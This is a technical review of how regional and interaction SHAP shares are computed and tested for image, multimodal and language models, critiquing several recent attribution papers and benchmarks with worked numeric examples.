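A score for a whole dataset combines interactions from many inputs and, as with pooled values, the result depends on whether the analyst takes absolute values before or after combining them. Swift and colleagues take absolute values for each patient and then add them up. Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *MSCR*, average the signed values over all inputs and then take absolute values.

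Suppose two inputs each have main effects of 2 and 1, but the interaction is +6 for one input and −6 for the other. Taking absolute values before averaging gives an interaction share of 12/(12 + 6), or 67%. Averaging first gives 0%, although both predictions depend heavily on the interaction. Main effects can cancel too. If they are 2 and 1 for one input and −2 and −1 for the other, and the interaction is 1 for both, averaging first gives an interaction share of 100%, while taking absolute values first gives 25%.

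The problem is worst with marginal replacement when the same inputs serve as cases and background. As the section on pooling explained, every Shapley value then averages to 0, so with two modalities, each average main effect is minus half the average interaction. The two average main effects together are therefore as large in magnitude as the average interaction, and the score is 50% for every network, unless the average interaction is 0, which leaves the score undefined.

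The MSCR training method rewards a network when its prediction from two modalities together is better than an average of separate predictions from each. In three tests, it raised the averaged InterSHAP score from 5.2% to 10.3%, from 4.7% to 9.2% and from 12.1% to 18.2%. These increases could come from stronger interactions, interactions that agree more often in sign, or main effects that cancel more.

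Better evidence comes from inputs that all the single-modality predictors got wrong. The MSCR networks were right on these inputs more often than the comparison networks in all nine settings. In one emotion-recognition test, for example, they were right 10.0% of the time, versus 5.9% for the comparison networks. This result doesn't rely on InterSHAP, and it supports the claim that the training helps networks combine modalities.

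*Multimodal Information Interactions Bottleneck for Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) also uses InterSHAP to argue that a training method encourages interactions, and repeats the measurement over 15 random seeds. Repetition shows whether the difference is stable across training runs, but it can't reveal cancellation between inputs, because the same cancellation can occur in every run. Reporting both the average signed interaction and the average absolute interaction would reveal it.

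### Interactions between patches and words

Wang and Wang (2025), in *MultiSHAP*, measure interactions on a finer scale, between each image patch and each text token. Their method draws random coalitions and, for every patch and token that are both absent from a coalition, calculates how much more the two contribute together than separately. The result is a table with a row for each patch and a column for each token. A positive entry for "banana" and the patch that shows one means the two reinforce each other.

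With 49 patches and 128 coalitions, one example took 70 seconds on a laptop. If the method samples coalitions uniformly, as the paper's algorithm does, a given patch and token are both absent in only about 32 of the 128. Uniform sampling also estimates a Banzhaf version of the interaction. The paper also mentions sampling by coalition size, which can produce the Shapley version.

Wang and Wang summarise a table with a synergy ratio, which is the sum of the positive entries divided by the sum of the absolute values of all entries. They interpret a ratio above 0.5 as a sign that the model mainly combines image and text cooperatively. The average ratio on four datasets ranged from 0.515 to 0.558. Sampling errors are as likely to be positive as negative and would alone give a ratio of about 0.5, so these averages may be largely noise.

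The ratio doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones either. A model that correctly denied that both dogs in a picture were white had a ratio of 0.41, and one that got the colour of a bottle top wrong had 0.62. Wang and Wang describe four patterns, in which reinforcement or suppression either helps or harms the answer, but any result would fit one of them. The average ratio was 0.61 for a genetic syndrome with very distinctive facial features, 0.59 for one with more variable features and 0.54 for one with few. One would expect this order if the model used the faces, but it involves only three syndromes.

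MultiSHAP's tables help find which word goes with which part of a picture, but the sum of their entries doesn't measure the interaction between the whole image and the whole text. Suppose a joint effect appears only when ten patches and ten words are all present. It adds 1/19 of its size to the Shapley interaction index of each patch-word pair, and there are 100 such pairs, so the sum is more than five times the effect. Treating the image and the text as two players measures their interaction correctly with four runs of the model.

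## Testing a regional share against the model's behaviour

A regional share summarises how a network's score changes as parts of an input are added or removed, so an analyst can check it by changing the region and running the network again. The tests below start with the one that needs the least computation, just two extra runs, and end with one that requires training a new network. Benchmarks use versions of these tests to compare attribution methods, but their results are harder to interpret than they seem.

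### Removing the region and keeping only the region

In a removal test, the analyst replaces only the region's contents and records how far the score falls. In a retention test, the analyst keeps only the region and records how far the score rises above the reference score. In the three-patch example, removing region A lowers the score from 9 to 1, a loss of 8, and keeping only A produces a rise of 2. The merged value of 5 is the average of these two results, whereas the pooled value is 6.

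With two regions, a region can only arrive first or last, so its merged value always equals the average of those two results. Repeating the two runs therefore checks only the software, because their scores already went into the calculation. With m regions, each of the two results has a weight of 1/m. For ten regions, they carry a fifth of the weight together, and the rest falls on coalitions that contain some but not all of the other regions.

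The two results are more informative separately than as an average. The loss minus the gain is the joint effect of the region and the rest of the input (8 − 2 = 6 for A). If the loss is smaller than the gain, the rest of the input can partly replace the region. In the photograph of two dogs from the first section, an analyst who ran only the removal test would conclude that neither dog mattered.

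A clearly nonzero result on either test shows that the score for this input depends on whether the region holds its original contents or the replacement. If both results are zero, the network may still depend on the region, because opposing effects within it can cancel out.

### Random regions of the same size

Removing any large piece of an image tends to change the model's score, so the analyst needs to compare the drop from removing the region with the drop from removing other areas of the same size and shape. The analyst can move the region's outline to, say, 100 random places and remove what lies under it each time. If removing a tumour lowers the score by 8 points and only five of the random removals lower it by more than 3, the tumour affects the score more than its size alone would explain.

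The three-patch example has only three possible regions of two patches:

| Region | Loss when removed | Gain when kept alone | Pooled value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 and a2 (region A) | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| a1 and b | 9 | 3 | 7 |
| a2 and b | 7 | 1 | 5 |

A is exactly average in every column. Its pooled share is as high as 67% because it contains two of the three patches, and any two patches would do about as well.

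Random regions make a poor comparison if they fall mostly on plain sky or a black border, where the replacement changes little. They work better when they match the tested region in the amount of change as well as the area. Yoshikawa, Kawashima and colleagues (2025) used a similar control for a different purpose in *Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic*. They added a fixed set of changes to image classifiers' parameters so that the classifiers could output their own attributions, and compared the result with random changes of the same overall size. Only the real changes brought an improvement.

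### A second replacement

Repeating the removal with a different replacement helps to separate the effect of losing the region's contents from the effect of the replacement itself. Suppose blacking out the lungs lowers the score by 8 points, but pasting in healthy lungs lowers it by only 1. Most of the 8-point drop then reflects how the network reacts to a black area, and a share based on black replacement gives little information about disease in the lungs.

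A replacement can also hide a region's importance. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, discuss a classifier that tells huskies from wolves only by the snow in the background. If an inpainting model fills in the missing background, it paints more snow and the score hardly changes. If it fills in the missing dog, it paints snow there too, which adds evidence for the label. The test would then wrongly suggest that the network doesn't use the background.

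If a region has a large effect under several quite different replacements, that is good evidence that its contents matter.

### Randomised weights

Picard and colleagues also describe an early sanity check for attribution methods, in which researchers progressively replaced a network's learned weights with random ones. If an attribution map barely changes when this is done, it reflects the image rather than what the network learned.

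Exact SHAP values depend on the network's scores, so they normally change when the weights do. An absolute regional share may still stay much the same. Consider a linear network with random weights that average zero. The SHAP value of pixel i is its weight times the difference between its brightness x_i and its baseline b_i, so

expected absolute value of pixel i = (average size of a weight) × |x_i − b_i|

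If the baseline is black and two regions of equal size have brightness 0.9 and 0.1, the bright region's expected absolute sum in an untrained network is nine times the dark region's, so its share is about 90%. If the trained network also gives it 90%, the share mostly reflects the regions' brightness. The analyst should therefore report the share from several randomised networks next to the share from the trained one.

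The test is most useful for approximations that use a network's internal workings, since their shortcuts can ignore the weights. Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) report in *HiLRP* that their method, which sends credit backwards through vision transformers, passed the test. Trained explainers are a special case. The explainer in *DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) doesn't use the network when it explains a new input, so randomising the network would leave its maps unchanged until someone retrained the explainer.

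Passing shows only that the share depends on the weights. A wrong share can depend on them too.

### Planted cues

In a planted-cue test, researchers train a network on data that contain a signal in a known place, such as a small white square in the corner of every pneumonia scan and no healthy scan. If the network learns to use the square, the corner should receive a large share.

The network might learn to recognise pneumonia from the lungs instead of the square, or use both. *AttributionLab* (2023) avoided this uncertainty by designing the data and setting the network's weights by hand, so the researchers knew which pixels it used. With a trained network, the analyst can add the square to healthy scans and erase it from pneumonia scans. If the predictions follow the square almost every time, an attribution that gives most of the credit to the lungs is wrong.

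The same image without the square is unsuitable as the background for the SHAP values, because every other pixel would match its replacement and get a value of 0. The square's share would then be 100% however little the network used it. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) had to avoid the same problem when they experimented with edited sentences. When the original sentence served as the background, the attribution scores were proportional to the changes they were supposed to detect.

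Even complete knowledge of a network doesn't determine every share. We have that knowledge in the three-patch example, but region A's share is still 67% if we pool and 56% if we merge. We can use a planted cue to find credit given to a region that the network ignores, or credit missing from one that it needs, but not to decide how to divide a joint effect.

### How a test's replacement decides the winner

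Benchmarks usually turn the removal test into a deletion score. They remove pixels in order, starting with those that an attribution method ranks highest, and measure how quickly the model's output falls. For an insertion score, they add pixels to a blank input in the same order and measure how quickly the output rises.

The choice of replacement can determine which method scores best. For example, a linear network might have two input pixels, p with a weight of 1 and a brightness of 0.9, and q with a weight of 3 and a brightness of 0.1.

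| How the test changes a pixel | Average change in score for p | Average change in score for q |
|---|---|---|
| Sets it to zero | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Adds random noise between 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

With a black baseline, the SHAP values are 0.9 for p and 0.3 for q. Although these values are exact, they rank p and q correctly for the first test but in the wrong order for the second.

Picard and colleagues proved the general result for linear models. Integrated gradients, gradient times input, Occlusion (which covers one area at a time) and RISE (which averages scores over many random masks) get the best deletion scores when the test sets pixels to zero. Saliency, which is the plain gradient, and SmoothGrad score best when the test adds uniform noise. So a benchmark that uses a single replacement partly measures how well each method matches that replacement.

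They found the same instability in a ResNet50 image classifier. They compared more than 15 methods on over 2,000 photographs with 11 replacements, and the methods' ranking on the deletion score depended strongly on the replacement. An earlier group had proposed a combined score to make such rankings consistent, but it didn't fully do so with this larger set of methods and replacements.

Insertion rankings were more stable, but about 80% of the insertion score came from images that were far from the training data in the network's internal representations. Methods can do well on this score by quickly moving such an image closer to the training data. Most of the deletion score came from images that were already closer. For a regional share, this is a reason to give the removal test somewhat more weight than the retention test, which puts a single region on an otherwise blank input.

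Picard and colleagues wanted a replacement that removes information without producing strange images, but none of the 11 they tested did both. Most still led to a confident prediction when they filled the entire image. Their alternative is an image optimised to bring activity in the network's last hidden layer close to zero. This gave a better compromise, but each network needs its own image, and the optimisation may not find the best one. It's a sensible extra replacement for a robustness check, but less suitable as the main one when the question involves a real comparison, such as diseased against healthy lungs.

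### Agg2Exp's choice of gradients

Zero replacement also affects the evidence behind Agg2Exp, the method that pools voxel values over organs in CT scans. Chrabaszcz and colleagues compared several ways to calculate the voxel values and concluded that gradient-based methods were more faithful than KernelSHAP. To test faithfulness, they set random groups of voxels to zero and measured the correlation between the voxels' attributions and the change in the network's output. The printed formula adds up the attributions of the whole scan, a total that would be the same for every group, so the intended sum is presumably over the removed voxels.

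Zero corresponds to the density of air in these scans, so setting a voxel to zero changes bone or muscle much more than lung tissue. If Picard and colleagues' result for linear models also holds here, zero replacement also helps integrated gradients. It would not help SmoothGrad, the method that Agg2Exp's main application uses, so the replacement probably isn't the whole explanation.

The size of the units matters more. The gradient methods gave every voxel its own value, while KernelSHAP gave one value to each organ or large cube. Suppose a cube contains two voxels with values of 1 and 0. KernelSHAP can compute the cube's total of 1 exactly, but if that total is spread evenly, each voxel gets 0.5. Both values are then wrong in a test that removes the voxels separately.

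Random groups of voxels make this disadvantage worse. If an organ makes up a tenth of a scan, about 95% of random groups of 10,000 voxels will contain between 940 and 1,060 of its voxels. Any given organ therefore loses nearly the same number of voxels in every group, and no group removes a whole organ. The benchmark is therefore evidence that gradients are better at finding influential voxels. Agg2Exp reports totals for organs, and a fair test of those totals would remove whole organs.

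### Faithfulness scores close to zero

*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent comparison that includes a SHAP method on vision transformers. It covers 13 attribution methods, including GradientSHAP, on 1,000 photographs and eight networks, one of them convolutional. One of its measures is Faithfulness Correlation, a common benchmark. For each image, the test removed 224 pixels, repeated this 20 times with different pixels, and calculated the correlation between the pixels' summed attributions and the change in the network's score.

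The average correlations ranged from −0.072 to +0.085, and GradientSHAP's ranged from −0.020 to +0.050. The 11 methods that worked on all eight networks showed no consistent differences in a statistical test (p = 0.57).

*HiLRP* reports the same range for 118 combinations of methods and networks, from a comparison of 14 existing methods on ten architectures. The two papers have the same lead author and share most of their scores, so this is not independent confirmation. GradientSHAP's scores differ between the papers. On the network EfficientViT-B1, its highest-valued pixel fell on the object in 64% of images according to *HiLRP* and 86% according to the benchmark, and neither paper explains the difference.

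*HiLRP* attributes the near-zero correlations to the networks being so robust that hiding an important area barely changes their output. The test's design explains the correlations at least as well. Each removal affected less than half a percent of an image's 50,176 pixels. The objects covered 18% of an image on average, so a typical removal took about 40 of an object's 9,000 pixels. The benchmark also converted all attributions to absolute values before testing them, so evidence against a label counted as evidence for it.

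Twenty repetitions are also very few. With 20 pairs of unrelated numbers, the correlation has a standard deviation of about 1/√19, or 0.23. This matches the typical spread between images that both papers report, so most of that spread is probably sampling noise.

The papers go too far when they compare the average correlations with this spread and conclude that the averages are indistinguishable from noise. Averaging over 1,000 images reduces noise of 0.23 to 0.007, so an average of 0.085 would be well above zero. *HiLRP* gives the sample for its full comparison as 100 images, which would make the noise 0.023 and the extremes less remarkable. The result of p = 0.57 better supports the conclusion that, with these settings, Faithfulness Correlation doesn't rank methods consistently across networks. The methods may still differ in faithfulness, and removing a whole region may still be informative.

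The benchmark's other faithfulness measure removed 448 pixels at a time. GradientSHAP was the only method with a positive score on all eight networks, but its scores were low, from 0.020 to 0.210. The differences between methods narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.055), so this is weak evidence for GradientSHAP.

### KernelSHAP with ten samples

Guo and colleagues ranked attribution methods on ten faithfulness measures and averaged the ranks. The table shows KernelSHAP's average rank among 15 methods, where 1 is best.

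| Images | DeiT (a vision transformer) | EfficientNet | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal scans | 4.2 | 10.9 | 12.1 |
| ImageNet photographs | 7.0 | 5.9 | 8.9 |

KernelSHAP ranked near the top for one network and near the bottom for another on the same kind of scan. The most likely reason is that the team sampled only ten coalitions per explanation. DeiT normally divides an image into 196 patches, so KernelSHAP's regression needs far more than ten coalitions to have a unique solution. These ranks are therefore almost no evidence of how accurately estimated Shapley values would perform.

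DeepSHAP, which needs no coalitions, had average ranks between 5.6 and 9.3 on the same six tasks. DeepFaith's own explainer came first on all six, with average ranks between 2.9 and 4.4. But Guo and colleagues used the ten measures to select its training examples and trained it on an objective very close to four of them. The explainer's lead therefore shows that a network can learn to do well on these measures, but it is much weaker evidence that the maps are right.

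The same maps can also score very differently on different measures. For DeepFaith's explanations of DeiT on photographs, Faithfulness Correlation was 0.026 and another measure, Monotonicity Correlation, was 0.884. Both compare summed attributions with changes in the output. The main difference is that Faithfulness Correlation draws its sets from all possible combinations of patches, while Monotonicity Correlation follows a fixed sequence of removals. On a table of health measurements with far fewer inputs, DeepFaith's Faithfulness Correlation was 0.788. The near-zero scores in Nishankar and colleagues' work therefore seem to result more from the measure and the number of inputs than from any particular attribution method.

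### A good ranking can hide a wrong total

Six of the ten measures that Guo and colleagues used depend only on the order of the patches. The other four use the sizes of the attributions, but they measure correlation, which can be high even when the regional shares are badly wrong.

Take the image from the section on estimation with 100 object pixels worth 0.01 each and 10,000 background pixels worth 0. The object's true share is 100%. Now halve every value and spread the missing 0.5 evenly over all 10,100 pixels. The values still add up to 1, but the object's total is 0.505 and its share is about 50%. For any set of k pixels,

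new sum = 0.5 × old sum + 0.5 × k / 10,100

If every removal takes the same number of pixels, the last term is constant, so the correlation with the change in score does not change, and neither does the order of the pixels. The two maps would therefore get the same results on deletion, insertion and fixed-size correlation tests, although one of them assigns half the prediction to an irrelevant background.

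A test of regional totals has to add or remove whole regions and compare each total with the size of the resulting change in score. In the three-patch example, the merged values of 5 for A and 4 for b predict that A alone will score 5 and b alone will score 4. The network's actual scores are 2 and 1, so both predictions are 3 too high. The pooled values of 6 and 3 are too high by 4 and 2. The mean squared error is 9 for the merged values and 10 for the pooled ones. No two numbers that add up to 9 can match both scores, because 6 of the 9 comes from the regions' joint effect. These errors are worth reporting with the shares because they measure how much the division into separate regions leaves out.

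Published tests of this kind are rare. The closest one in this report is in *HiLRP*, which compares attribution maps with sampled Shapley values of image segments. The table shows its rank correlations for three networks, based on 50 images and 64 orderings of the segments per image, with margins of error of about 0.06.

| Method | Swin-T | PVT-v2 | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiLRP | 0.528 | 0.531 | 0.417 |
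| Grad-CAM | 0.515 | 0.449 | 0.077 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.312 | 0.260 | 0.321 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.192 | 0.279 | 0.281 |

Integrated gradients satisfies completeness and is closely related to GradientSHAP, but it agreed poorly with the segments' own Shapley values. This could be due to its use of partly faded images, a different replacement, or noise in the Shapley estimates, and the comparison doesn't separate these causes. The result appears to contradict Chrabaszcz and colleagues' preference for gradients. At least part of the conflict comes from the difference in measures, since one test removed scattered voxels and the other measured the value of whole segments. The *HiLRP* comparison still uses ranks, so it doesn't show whether any method gets the sizes of the shares right.

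A method can pass a localisation test even when the sum of its pixel values is far from the logit. *HiLRP* also examines an older method that passes credit backwards and should preserve the total from layer to layer. On four of five networks, the credit reaching the pixels summed to zero, and on the fifth it summed to about three times the logit. The highest-valued pixel still fell on the object in 80% to 98% of images. HiLRP's own pixel values summed to between 13% and 77% of the logit, so a share calculated from them describes only the part of the logit that reached the pixels.

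One localisation score in *Does Explainability Transfer?* is a regional share, the fraction of absolute attribution inside the object's outline. For the same images and the same network, EfficientViT-B2, this share was 27% with Grad-CAM, which weights the network's late feature maps by their gradients, and 57% with VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies when noise is added. The benchmark treats a higher share as better, which assumes that the network relied on the object. Removing the objects and measuring the loss would test that assumption.

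### SHAP values of features inside a language model

An analyst can also test attributions by changing a model's internal activity. Xie and Al-Moubayed used a sparse autoencoder to break the activity of GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, down into thousands of features. They trained a linear classifier on those features to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, and calculated SHAP values for the classifier's score. To test the values, they increased each of 116 features in turn and measured how the language model's preference for the word "wonderful" over "awful" changed.

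The size of a feature's average SHAP value correlated at 0.256 with the size of its effect. For direction, the correlation was −0.054, indistinguishable from zero, compared with 0.410 for the classifier's own weights.

This looks like a serious failure of SHAP, but most of the problem with direction probably comes from averaging. For a linear classifier,

average SHAP value of a feature = its weight × (its average activity in the test sentences − its average activity in the background sentences)

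The test and background sentences are random samples from the same collection, so the bracket differs from zero only by chance. Its sign is nearly random, so multiplying the weight by the bracket destroys the weight's information about direction. The section on pooling described the same kind of cancellation.

The results for individual sentences fit this explanation. When Xie and Al-Moubayed compared each sentence's SHAP values with the effects of switching features off, the correlation for direction was 0.135, compared with −0.158 for the averaged values. The correlation is still weak, but some weakness is expected because the SHAP values explain the classifier, while the test measures the language model's output.

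Attribution methods agreed with one another much better than with the model's behaviour. For a second classifier with a hidden layer, the correlations between SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input ranged from 0.42 to 0.80. An analyst who gets similar shares from two related methods has therefore learned little about whether either share is right.

The team also planted cues by adding an emotional clause to 100 neutral sentences. When they compared a random feature that the edit had changed with one that it hadn't, SHAP scored the changed feature higher 79% of the time. When they deleted the only emotional word from a sentence, the figure was 52%, close to chance. The language model's output moved in the expected direction in 77% of the deletions, so the edit usually had an effect that SHAP failed to locate. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion causes small changes in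 many features. This is a reason for planted-cue tests to insert cues rather than rely on removing them.

### When the model already knows the answer

Removal tests on prompts have a further complication, because a language model may already have learned a document's contents during training. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) studied this in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, using 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, each with six passages. They trained a copy of each model on the source of three of the passages and excluded the source of the other three from that training.

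They ran removal and retention tests on the passages that four attribution methods ranked highest. The table shows the results for the single top passage and the original version of Qwen3-32B. All figures are percentages of the accuracy that the model gained from the full set of passages.

| Method | Gain from the top passage alone | Loss when only that passage is missing |
|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 57% | 7% |
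| TokenShapley | 62% | 5% |
| AttriBoT | 56% | 7% |
| TracLLM | 86% | 25% |

The passages were highly redundant. TokenShapley's top passage alone recovered 62% of the gain, but removing it lost only 5%, because the other five passages could usually make up for it. If the top passage is one player and the other five together are the second, the top passage's merged share is the average of these two figures, about 34%. Reporting only one of the two tests would make the passage look either decisive or nearly useless.

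Trinh and colleagues also point out that common tests favour methods that resemble them. A test that removes one passage at a time suits AttriBoT, which approximates the effect of each such removal. A test of how well attributions predict the effects of removing combinations of passages suits ContextCite, which fits a linear model to those effects. With Llama 3 8B on one set of questions, ContextCite scored 0.87 on the second test and TokenShapley scored 0.12.

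TokenShapley scored low on this test, although it succeeded at finding source passages in Xiao and colleagues' experiment. Its value function scores matches found in the document, whereas the test measures changes in the model's own probabilities. A method can therefore be good at finding sources without measuring what the model relied on. Similarly, the language-prior score from the section on pooling correlates with wrong answers, which shows that it is useful but not that its values are faithful.

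After the extra training, the methods ranked the passages differently, and the overlap between the old and new rankings was only 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical. Trinh and colleagues count this as a fault, because a passage that supports an answer still supports it when the model has learned the same facts elsewhere. That is a fair requirement for a citation tool, but a measure of what affects the output should change, since a model that knows the answer depends less on the passage.

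They also tried to use the attributions to tell which passages came from the training material, but the best result was 52%, where guessing would give 50%. A low value can mean that a passage is irrelevant or that the model already learned its contents in training. Neither the value alone nor the removal test can distinguish the two, because deleting a passage from the prompt doesn't remove what the model learned. Running the question with no passages helps to separate the cases. If the model still answers correctly, a small share for a document may only mean that the model could answer without it.

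## What a regional share does and does not show

If the lungs account for 62% of a pneumonia prediction, it follows with few extra assumptions that the network uses the lungs, though in a weaker sense than most readers expect. Readers may also conclude that the network would answer differently if the lungs looked different, that regions with small shares can be ignored, or that the lungs are where the disease shows, but these conclusions require more assumptions.

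### "The network uses this region"

With a single baseline or marginal replacement, a region that never affects the network's score has pooled and merged values of 0, because every pixel in it is a null player. A non-zero value, if computed exactly, therefore proves that the score depends on the region for at least some inputs. This does not hold for conditional replacement, which can also assign non-zero values to regions that are only correlated with those the network uses, or for estimates, which can differ from 0 by chance.

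"Some inputs" may not include the image being explained. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) shows this with a model that switches between two formulas. In a smaller version, regions s, p and q are each 0 or 1, and the score equals p if s is 0 and q if s is 1. Region s could be a marker on a chest X-ray that indicates whether the view is from the front or the side. In our image, s is 0 and p and q are both 1, so the score is 1 and depends on p but not on q. If the background contains all eight combinations equally often, the average score is 0.5, which leaves 0.5 to divide among the regions.

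| Region | Change if it arrives first | Changes if it arrives second | Change if it arrives last | SHAP value | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.25 | 0.25 after q, 0.5 after s | 0.5 | 0.375 | 75% |
| q | 0.25 | 0.25 after p, 0 after s | 0 | 0.125 | 25% |
| s | 0 | 0.25 after p, −0.25 after q | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Region q gets a quarter of the total because half of the background images have s = 1, and on those the network uses q. The switch determines which region the network uses, but its share is zero because its effects cancel: it raises the score when only p is present and lowers it by the same amount when only q is present.

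This cancellation happens within one player's value, so taking absolute values afterwards doesn't reveal it. An analyst who uses random orders can reveal it by recording each individual change and reporting the average size of the changes next to the value. For s, that average is 1/12.

Amoukou and Brunel also write that Shapley values can credit a feature that is irrelevant both locally and globally. They count a feature as globally irrelevant if it does not mark the boundaries between formulas, even if another formula uses it. A feature with no role in any formula or boundary gets 0, as the null-player property requires.

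### Regions that settle the score

In *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) argue that cancellations like this make SHAP's value function unfit for explanation. They instead want a score that is 0 for irrelevant features and nonzero for relevant ones. A set of features is sufficient if keeping those features unchanged guarantees the same output, or nearly the same, whatever the other features contain. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any member makes it insufficient, and a feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set.

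The smallest counterexample to SHAP comes from Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*. With two regions in place of their two features, it looks like this:

| Region A | Region B | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The image to explain has 1 in both regions, and the background is all four rows. Keeping A guarantees a score of 1 whatever B contains, so A is relevant and B is not. The average score is 0.75 with neither region fixed, 1 with A fixed, 1.25 with B fixed and 1 with both fixed. Fixing A raises the average by 0.25 if A comes first and lowers it by 0.25 if A comes second, so its SHAP value is 0. Fixing B raises the average by 0.5 if B comes first and leaves it unchanged if B comes second, so its SHAP value is 0.25, which is 100% of the total.

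In their general table, a parameter can make B's value arbitrarily large while A's stays at 0. They build similar examples from yes-or-no classifiers, functions with a limited rate of change and infinitely differentiable functions, so a network's smoothness doesn't rule out the problem.

One can reply that relevance and SHAP values measure different things. B is irrelevant only while A keeps its content. If A's content is replaced, B can move the score from −0.5 to 1.5, and a SHAP value averages over both cases. The 0.25 summarizes v correctly, whereas a positive value for a region that the network never uses would not.

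I find this reply sound as far as it goes, but it doesn't rescue the sentence that people usually write.

It is false here to say that the prediction depended on B, because with A in place, B could contain anything without changing the score. The removal test from the previous section shows this, since the score stays at 1 when B is replaced.

Relevance is also hard to apply to images. A set of pixels is sufficient only if no possible content in the rest of the image would change the output. Almost any sizeable part of a photograph could hold another object that changes the label, so most regions would count as relevant.

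Marques-Silva and colleagues' own repair keeps Shapley's formula and changes only the value function:

v(S) = 1 if S is sufficient, and 0 otherwise

In the example, A gets 1 and B gets 0. Adding a feature can never make a sufficient set insufficient, so no change is negative and the changes cannot cancel out. An irrelevant feature never turns an insufficient set into a sufficient one, so even a sampled estimate of its value is exactly 0. However, the values now divide the credit for guaranteeing the prediction instead of the network's score.

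Proving that a set of pixels is sufficient is rarely feasible for a large network. The group's software, nuSHAP, instead accepts a set if every sampled input that matches the image on those pixels gets the same prediction. A set can pass this check because no sampled input matches the image on those pixels.

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) compared the top five features from nuSHAP and the SHAP software on 11 datasets. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, the average overlap ranged from 0.84 for a small dataset of iris flowers to 0 for handwritten digits. The paper reports essentially no correlation between the two tools, but this is too strong for the iris dataset. Low overlap is also expected when two tools use different value functions, and it doesn't show which function is better.

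### Additive explanations of transformers

Another objection is specific to transformers. *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (2024) argues that a sum of separate token contributions is the wrong way to describe them, because an attention step takes a weighted average over tokens. The weights add up to 1, so more weight on one token leaves less for the others. If the input is one word repeated, the average stays the same however often the word occurs, whereas a sum would keep growing.

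The paper's alternative, SLALOM, gives each token two numbers, a value and an importance:

score = Σ (weight of token i) × (value of token i), where weight of token i = exp(importance of i) / Σ exp(importance of j)

On synthetic data, SLALOM described the outputs of language models such as BERT and GPT-2 more accurately than an additive model with 15 times as many parameters.

SHAP values don't require an additive network, because the Shapley formula works for any value function v. But competition for attention changes what they mean. Suppose patch A has a value of 6, patch B has a value of 0, and the two get equal attention weight when both are present. If the analyst blocks attention to absent patches, A alone scores 6, B alone scores 0, and the two together score 3. The SHAP values are 4.5 for A and −1.5 for B, or shares of 150% and −50%. B's share is negative because B takes half of the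 attention weight away from A, even though B contains no evidence against the label.

In *Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers*, Bruintjes and van Gemert (2025) defend using KernelSHAP on images by pointing out that SLALOM's theoretical argument needs identical tokens. Vision transformers add a position embedding, numbers that mark each patch's place, so two patches are very unlikely to be identical. This addresses the proof but not the underlying problem, since A and B in the example are different tokens. BERT and GPT-2 also add position information to words, so images are less of a special case than Bruintjes and van Gemert suggest.

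They also argue that KernelSHAP performed well on real data in SLALOM's own experiments. The evidence for this is mixed. On film reviews, scores from one version of SLALOM agreed better than SHAP's with simple word statistics and with the words that people attended to, but neither comparison measures what the network used. For a transformer, a regional share is still a valid summary of v, but a negative share doesn't establish that the region contains opposing evidence.

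### "The answer would change if the region changed"

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies whether attributions reveal how a model responds to changes near the input. Its theorems cover every attribution method that satisfies completeness and is linear. A method is linear if, whenever the score is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole score.

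SHAP with marginal replacement has both properties, and so does integrated gradients for sufficiently smooth networks. When the score is such a sum, the two properties together fix the attribution of feature j:

attribution of j = f_j(its value in the image) − average of f_j over the background

The formula uses the function's values only at the image and at the baseline. Suppose region A has a uniform brightness of 0.8 and the baseline is black. The table shows how much A adds to the score at several brightness levels in four networks.

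| Network | Brightness 0 | 0.7 | 0.8 (the image) | 0.9 | A's SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 0 |

If the rest of the image always adds 5, A's share is 50% in the first three networks. Making A slightly brighter raises the score in network 1, lowers it in network 2 and does nothing in network 3. For images close to this one, network 4 behaves exactly like network 1, but A's share in network 4 is 0%.

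The main theorem generalises this example. It assumes that the class of models is rich enough that, for any behaviour near the input, it includes models that behave that way nearby and consist of two linear pieces elsewhere. Moderately large networks of ReLU units, which turn negative numbers into 0 and leave positive ones unchanged, meet this condition. The theorem also assumes that the background includes some cases outside the neighbourhood of the input.

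Now take two rival behaviours, such as "the score rises with this feature" and "the score falls with it", and any rule that chooses between them from the attributions alone. The theorem states that

(worst-case chance of being right if the first holds) + (worst-case chance of being right if the second holds) ≤ 1

A coin flip achieves 1, so no rule is guaranteed to beat guessing. Two attribution methods could agree perfectly and both fail in this way, so the result does not prove that attribution methods must disagree, although Sarpong and Commey summarise it that way.

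The guarantee is about the worst network in the class, and the networks people train may be easier to interpret. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also looked at averages over a simple family of functions, f(x) = axⁿ − x, at x = 1, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. They conclude that the attribution and the slope differ in sign at least a quarter of the time. For instance, with a = 1, n = 2 and a background split equally between −0.8 and 0.8, the attribution is 0 − 0.64 = −0.64, but the slope is +1.

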